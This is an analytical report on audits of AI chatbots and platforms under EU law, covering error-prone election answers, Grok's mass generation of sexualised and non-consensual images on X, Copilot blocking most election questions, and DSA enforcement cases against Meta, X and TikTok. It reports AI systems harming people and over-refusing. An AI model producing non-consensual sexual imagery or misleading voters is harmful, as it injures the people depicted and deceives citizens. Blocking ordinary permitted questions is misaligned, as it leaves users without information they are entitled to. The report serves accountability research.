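In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of about 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. Many of the problems concerned sources. The German broadcaster DW reported that 20% of the answers had major factual errors.

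Newer models did better on a narrower test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC reports from the same day. The best systems got over 90% right when the questions were multiple-choice, but scored 11% to 13% lower when they had to write their own answers. Voters usually ask open questions, so the lower scores are more relevant.

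In the largest recent election test, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good studied seven AI services before the 2026 midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the study covered 151,872 answers and found large differences between services and between English and Spanish.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of the answers Anthropic's Claude gave to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

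Another review found error rates of up to 48% in 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, according to Wilkins (2026) in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

The results are more encouraging for a different task, advising people on whom to vote for. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash using the policy views of 6,022 Germans surveyed after the 2025 election. Gemini recommended the same party as an expert model for just under 70% of them, and in just over 10% of cases its choice risked a poor match with the voter's views. But the researchers gave Gemini the voters' full preferences, and most people asking a chatbot for advice would probably tell it less.

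There is still no standard audit for chatbots in elections, as *Polistemics* points out, so each of these rates depends on the audit's questions and its definition of an error. Chatbots still get election facts wrong, and how often depends heavily on the chatbot. The 31% from 2023 is not a current figure, because Microsoft has changed the product many times since.

### Grok's images

Bing Chat gave its wrong answers privately to the people who asked, while Grok posted its images in public, often in reply to someone else's post. In December 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photos.

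On 2 January 2026, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users. All were from the eight days up to New Year's Day. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled each image, estimating the gender and age of any person shown, whether they were a public figure, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

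It put 53% of the images in the minimal-attire category, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. Public figures appeared in 6% of all images. Bouchaud also found Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda.

Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions for minimal attire and gender. With a sample that small, the minimal-attire figure could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, but it still shows that such images were very common on Grok.

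In 2% of the images, or about 400, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. This figure includes people in any kind of clothing, so it is not a measure of sexualised images of minors. Bouchaud went through these images by hand and found 30, or 0.15% of the full sample, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

Minimal attire also does not prove that Grok undressed anyone, although some press reports read the 53% that way. A user could have asked for an invented character on a beach, or edited a photo of someone already wearing a bikini. Separate evidence does point to abuse. Words about women's clothing and its removal were prominent in the image requests, and Bouchaud documents cases in which strangers had Grok sexualise pictures that teenagers had posted of themselves.

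About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. But this figure covers all mentions, including ordinary questions, so it doesn't measure how many people had their pictures altered without consent.

Later that month, AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) overstated some of these findings. It describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, whereas the first report had found that at least a quarter were. It also states that 83% of the people making requests appeared male, but Bouchaud's figure applied only to users whose profile picture showed a face, fewer than a third of the total.

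The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). That would be an average of about 190 images a minute.

Children account for about 0.8% of the Center's total. In Bouchaud's sample, the 30 images of girls and young women make up about 0.3% of those showing minimal attire. The two studies used different definitions and covered different periods, so some difference is expected. Both suggest a small share, but at Grok's volume that still means thousands of images. The Center did not estimate how many images were made without consent either. When AFP asked xAI, which develops Grok, for comment, it got an automated reply: "Legacy Media Lies."

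### What X changed

On 9 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users, who had accounted for 22% of the images, then accounted for virtually all of them. AI Forensics objected that X was making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

AI Forensics took another sample on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. It interpreted this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. That is likely, but X had also changed who could use the tool, and many of the people who had been requesting such images may have lost access. The brief doesn't give separate figures for subscribers before and after 9 January, which would help distinguish the two effects.

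On 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop Grok's account on the platform from creating intimate images of people. It also promised to block all users from generating pictures of people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal, though AFP could not establish where the block would apply.

These changes applied to Grok on X. Grok also has its own website and app, where xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that some of the people shown may have been minors. It passed these cases to French regulators and Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of illegal content. On 20 January, five days after X's announcement, users could still get Grok to produce sexualised images of people.

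## What do Faddoul and AI Forensics want from EU rules?

AI Forensics mostly wants the EU to enforce an existing law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It also wants similar duties for chatbots, and Faddoul has asked for funding and legal protection for the outside researchers who supply regulators with evidence. Faddoul made some of these arguments himself in interviews, and others come from reports he co-wrote. The organisation's policy brief on Grok lists no authors.

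### What the DSA requires of the largest services

The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks their services create, such as harm to elections or children's rights. Under Article 35, they must reduce those risks, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. A platform could, for example, give expected watch time less weight in its ranking. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

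Two other articles let outsiders check the company's work. Article 37 requires independent audits, and the auditors can look inside the company, which AI Forensics can't do. Article 40 gives researchers access to data. Szymielewicz, of the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon, writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that neither is working well yet. Szymielewicz adds that the companies' first risk reports relied heavily on recycled material and neglected the risks of their own designs.

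Companies can also refuse to hand over data. Marsh describes in *Sexualized images on X* how AlgorithmWatch asked X in June 2025 for data to help it find accounts promoting "nudify" apps. X rejected the application, saying it had not shown a link to systemic risks in the EU, the same wording it had used to reject many other researchers. X never answered AlgorithmWatch's complaint. Apple's and Google's app stores provided their data fairly readily.

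The AI Act treats an AI system as a product and concentrates on what its maker does before release.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Services that carry users' content or search the web | AI systems and general-purpose models |
| Heaviest duties for general services or models | Services with over 45 million EU users | Models with "systemic risk", mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
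| Main timing | While the service is running | Before release, with some duties afterwards |
| Outside checks | Published risk reports, independent audits, data for researchers | Mostly requests for information by the Commission |

AI Forensics says it wants algorithms to be "adjustable and avoidable", and Article 38 of the DSA goes a small way towards this by obliging the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. According to Szymielewicz, these feeds are usually chronological or full of trending posts, and many people who try one switch back, so the company can claim that users prefer the original. YouChoose.ai, the YouTube tool from Faddoul's time at Tracking Exposed, went further by letting someone other than the platform pick the recommendations. Panoptykon campaigned in 2021 for the DSA to make platforms accept rival recommender systems, but the final law does not require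 it.

Platforms can change their feeds when they want to. Facebook made 63 temporary changes before the 2020 US election, Szymielewicz notes, but outsiders still know little about what those changes did. It's harder to say what a better feed would contain. One proposal is to reward posts that draw constructive responses from people on opposing political sides. Another is to rank credible news outlets higher, which requires someone to decide which outlets are credible.

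### Enforcement, politics and the charge of censorship

In *We can have retaliation against us*, a 2026 interview with Ströbele Romero for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Faddoul called the DSA "definitely the most important" law for AI Forensics' work. He argued that only a market as large as the EU can impose rules on the biggest technology companies. He also likes the idea of systemic risk because it covers many harms, from election interference to gender-based violence, which makes the law flexible.

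Faddoul complains about a drawback of that flexibility in the same interview. The DSA is too big to enforce all at once, so officials choose what to prioritise. They favour subjects on which Europe and the United States agree, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and put climate disinformation last. Faddoul also objects to political leaders weighing DSA decisions against their relations with other countries, because this teaches platforms and hostile politicians that pressure works. A law with narrower, fixed duties would be less open to political influence, but it might not have covered something like Grok's images.

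The same breadth worries people who see the DSA as a threat to free speech. On 23 December 2025, the US State Department placed visa restrictions on five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The department accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring American views, Indicator reports.

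Faddoul calls it "complete nonsense" that the EU's fine on X censors American speech, and he has a good case. The Commission fined X €120 million at the end of 2025, partly for denying researchers access to public data, and giving researchers data doesn't remove anyone's posts. The censorship objection is stronger against the rule that platforms must reduce risks to civic debate, because a platform can comply by making lawful posts harder to find. Visa bans on researchers and former officials are a strange way to defend free speech, but the concern about lawful posts remains.

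AI Forensics has already faced some of this pressure. According to Faddoul, the Commission had to give X its case file, the US Department of Justice obtained the file from X, and after the fine the department leaked it with AI Forensics' name unredacted. He says the Commission gives the organisation no help with the legal risks. He wants a "safe harbour" (legal protection for public-interest researchers) and institutional support when foreign actors attack them. He does not ask for more information about the Commission's cases, because knowing less protects his staff.

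Faddoul also asks for flexible funding. Much of the available EU money goes to three-year projects with ten or more partner organisations, but he points out that nobody can predict three years ahead what will need auditing. Age verification, for example, became a priority in less than two years.

Both requests are reasonable, though a safe harbour would need to define public-interest research carefully, because the tools auditors use to record a feed can also harvest personal data. AI Forensics would itself benefit from both. Regulators already pay it for some investigations, and its independence from them matters as much as its independence from platforms.

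### From an audit of Meta's ads to a Commission case

In April 2024, two months before the European Parliament elections, AI Forensics published *No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024), a study of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Bouchaud did the research. Faddoul told DIGIT that the elections were "a critical first test" of the DSA.

Meta requires advertisers to declare political ads, which must then carry a label naming who paid. To find undeclared ones, Bouchaud used Meta's Ad Library, a public database that Article 39 of the DSA requires. He trained a language model on more than 3,000 hand-labelled ads and ran it on 30 million ads launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024.

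The study estimated that advertisers had failed to declare 66% of political ads, and that Meta had caught fewer than 5% of those. Meta did best in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, where it caught 22.8%. When Meta labelled an undeclared ad as political, it was wrong 60% of the time.

Companies often dismiss outside audits because of their samples, as YouTube and Google did. Meta could hardly do so here, since the model scored every ad launched in those two months. The audit's weak point is the model itself, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.88 on ads held back from the labelled set. Political ads were probably far more common in that set than in the full database. Bouchaud told CNRS News in *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024) that only about 2% of the 30 million ads were political. If the model wrongly flagged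 even 1% of the other 29.4 million, 294,000 ads would have been falsely counted as political ads that Meta had missed.

The interview also gives two incompatible figures for the political ads Meta missed. If 2% of ads were political, they would number 600,000, and Bouchaud says Meta failed to identify 95% of them, or about 9,500 a day. A moment later he puts the figure at 1,300 a day. The report's result for ads naming President Emmanuel Macron is simpler and more convincing. Meta had caught only 16.3% of the 293 undeclared political ads in France that named him.

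Bouchaud then linked ads whose texts were copies, translations or rewordings of each other. This exposed 3,826 ads that the pro-Russian network Doppelgänger had run in France and Germany since August 2023. Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of them. Previous investigators had found only a few hundred, and Meta had said the operation had a low impact on its platform.

According to the report's summary, the ads reached over 38 million accounts. This is the sum of each ad's reach, according to a footnote, so someone who saw ten of the ads could be counted ten times. The study's web page, AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), changed the figure to "over 38 million users" and added Italy and Poland to the countries.

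Reach is also weak evidence of persuasion. *Influence by Design* (CheckFirst, 2025) used leaked documents from the Russian company behind the ads to estimate that the ads drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000. That is about one click for every 300 views in the 2024 count, even though CheckFirst's estimate covers more than twice as many ads. People can absorb a caricature without clicking on it, so Meta's "low impact" is not proven either. But Meta was taking money for propaganda from a company under EU sanctions, which is bad whatever the effect on voters.

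AI Forensics asked the Commission to open a case against Meta under Article 35. Its report came out on 17 April, and on 30 April the Commission opened formal proceedings covering deceptive advertising and disinformation. Bouchaud says he had told the Commission about his findings. AI Forensics said the investigation came "just two weeks after" its report, while CheckFirst presented it as a follow-up to its own work on fraudulent ads, according to a list of reactions by EU DisinfoLab.

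The Commission based its decision on Meta's risk report from September 2023, Meta's answers to its questions, public reports and its own analysis, according to DataGuidance's *EU: Commission opens formal proceeding against Facebook and Instagram*. The study could be among those public reports. But the Commission had probably started work before the study appeared, since Meta had already answered formal questions and thirteen days is very little time to build a case. The study may have affected the timing or scope of the case, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

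The ads continued despite the case. CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads*, produced with AI Forensics, found that Meta approved at least 275 more pro-Russian ads between 1 and 27 May, with a combined reach of over three million accounts.

The Commission reached a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, 31 months after opening the case and long after the elections. The finding concerns scam ads rather than political ones. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess the risk of scams or do enough against the fake accounts that post them in bulk. Bouchaud and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that Meta had moderated fewer than 0.1% of the cryptocurrency scam ads in a network reaching at least 128 million accounts. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

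Meta's database was also better than its competitors', as Bouchaud and colleagues acknowledge. X's did not show what the ads said. A company that publishes good data makes itself easier to investigate, so the EU has to punish companies that withhold data if it wants others to follow Meta's example.

### Other cases against platforms

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing the breaches that led to the €120 million fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

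The TikTok case is at an earlier stage. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (6 November 2026) reported that the EU had demanded changes to the "For You" feed. A monthly round-up by the European Commission (2026) lists a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA. Amnesty International had tested the same feed in 2023 with technical help from AI Forensics, but that does not show that the Commission relied on the results of that test.

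### Chatbots between two laws

The EU adopted the DSA shortly before ChatGPT came out, and its rules assume that users write the content. In *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"*, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) argue that companies whose chatbots people use as search engines make editorial choices in two ways. They shape a model's behaviour through training, and they filter individual questions and answers once people are using it. The AI Act deals mainly with training and the DSA with something closer to filtering, so Faddoul and his co-authors want the EU to apply both laws.

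They give Copilot as an example of how little outsiders know about the filters. Within three months, Copilot went from blocking 90% of English questions about the 2024 EU elections to blocking 30%. Microsoft may have had a good reason, since the elections were over by then, but there was no public oversight of this change to what voters could ask.

Whether the DSA covered a chatbot depended on where the company offered it. Copilot fell under the DSA because Microsoft had built it into Bing, a very large search engine. Gemini's status was unclear because Google ran it at a separate web address, although Google's AI summaries appear directly in its search results. ChatGPT was a standalone product, and nobody knew whether the DSA applied to it. Çetin and colleagues suspect that companies can design products to avoid DSA duties.

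Even Copilot did not fit neatly under the DSA. Microsoft argued that its filters were not "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because Copilot's answers did not come from users, but it still described the filters in its transparency report. Responsibility was also split between OpenAI, which trained the underlying model, and Microsoft, which ran the service.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine after OpenAI reported around 159 million monthly users, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

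This is close to what Çetin and colleagues had recommended, but it doesn't answer one of their questions. The DSA protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content. If ChatGPT counts as an intermediary, OpenAI might claim the same protection for answers its own model wrote.

### The January 2026 brief on Grok

AI Forensics applied these ideas to Grok in a brief published on 20 January 2026. Under the DSA, when someone reports illegal content posted by a user, the platform must remove it promptly or risk liability. AI Forensics argues that this comes too late when a chatbot makes the image itself, so the chatbot's developer also has to prevent harmful images through training and filters.

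X already had duties under the DSA, and the brief argues that because Grok was part of X, X should have assessed whether it made existing risks worse. X's risk reports described generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok. The DSA did not cover Grok's own website and app at the time.

The AI Act required AI-generated images to carry a machine-readable mark, but this does not help a woman whose photo someone has altered. Stricter duties would apply if Grok's model counted as posing a systemic risk, and AI Forensics argues that the model's reach through X should weigh in that decision. Grok's developer, xAI, had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits it to identifying risks from sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The code is voluntary, but the brief argues that the EU's AI Office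 could open an investigation based on these commitments.

xAI's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces. AI Forensics replies that users didn't need to trick Grok, because simple requests worked, and that the company could have foreseen the abuse. Grok could also look up current events and public figures, and it published its images on a platform with over 500 million users. X and xAI belonged to the same owner, so they could easily coordinate.

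The brief therefore asks the Commission to make model developers and the platforms that use their models jointly responsible for reducing systemic risks. This is easy with Grok because the same company develops the model and runs the platform. Where the companies are separate, as with OpenAI and Microsoft, each could blame the other unless the rules set out each company's duties.

AI Forensics also wants regulators to evaluate both the decision to use filters and how well they work. This is practical because regulators can tell a serious effort from a token one, even though no filter will catch everything. They would also have to count the harmless requests that a filter blocks. Suppose users make 10,000 abusive requests and a million harmless ones. A filter that stops 98% of the abusive requests lets 200 through, but if it also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it turns away 10,000 of them.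 If regulators counted only the abusive requests that got through, a chatbot that refused everything would get the best score.

The brief defines abuse to include not only sexually explicit images but also pictures that put a woman in a bikini or remove a Muslim woman's hijab without her consent. It also objects that an EU directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise sexual deepfakes only when someone makes them accessible to many people. This objection is sound, because a victim can suffer from an image that circulates among a few classmates. But a filter cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented, so enforcing the broader definition will either block more innocent edits or depend on victims to complain.

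The brief recommends that member states extend monitoring and reporting duties to all developers of general-purpose models, but member states cannot amend the AI Act on their own because it is an EU regulation.

### New rules or better enforcement?

On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply under the AI Act.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that adding rules is the best approach. Vergnolle argues that X already had to assess Grok, either as part of its own service or as a related system, but that none of its three annual reports did so. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that the Commission could act under existing law, and warns that if it can't enforce the DSA against such clearly illegal content, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive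 design.

Most of the AI Forensics brief is compatible with this view. Its first requests are for investigations of X and xAI and for guidance on how the two laws fit together, neither of which requires new legislation. Faddoul's complaints are also mainly about enforcement.

But the DSA could be enforced only against Grok on X, while Grok's separate website and app would still need their own legal basis. ChatGPT's designation shows that a standalone chatbot can qualify if it works as a search engine and has enough users. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users at the end of 2025. If that figure is worldwide, more than half of them would have to be in the EU for Grok to reach the 45 million threshold by itself. A ban that applies regardless of size is useful against standalone services like Grok and the many small nudification apps that will never have that many users.

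The Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December.
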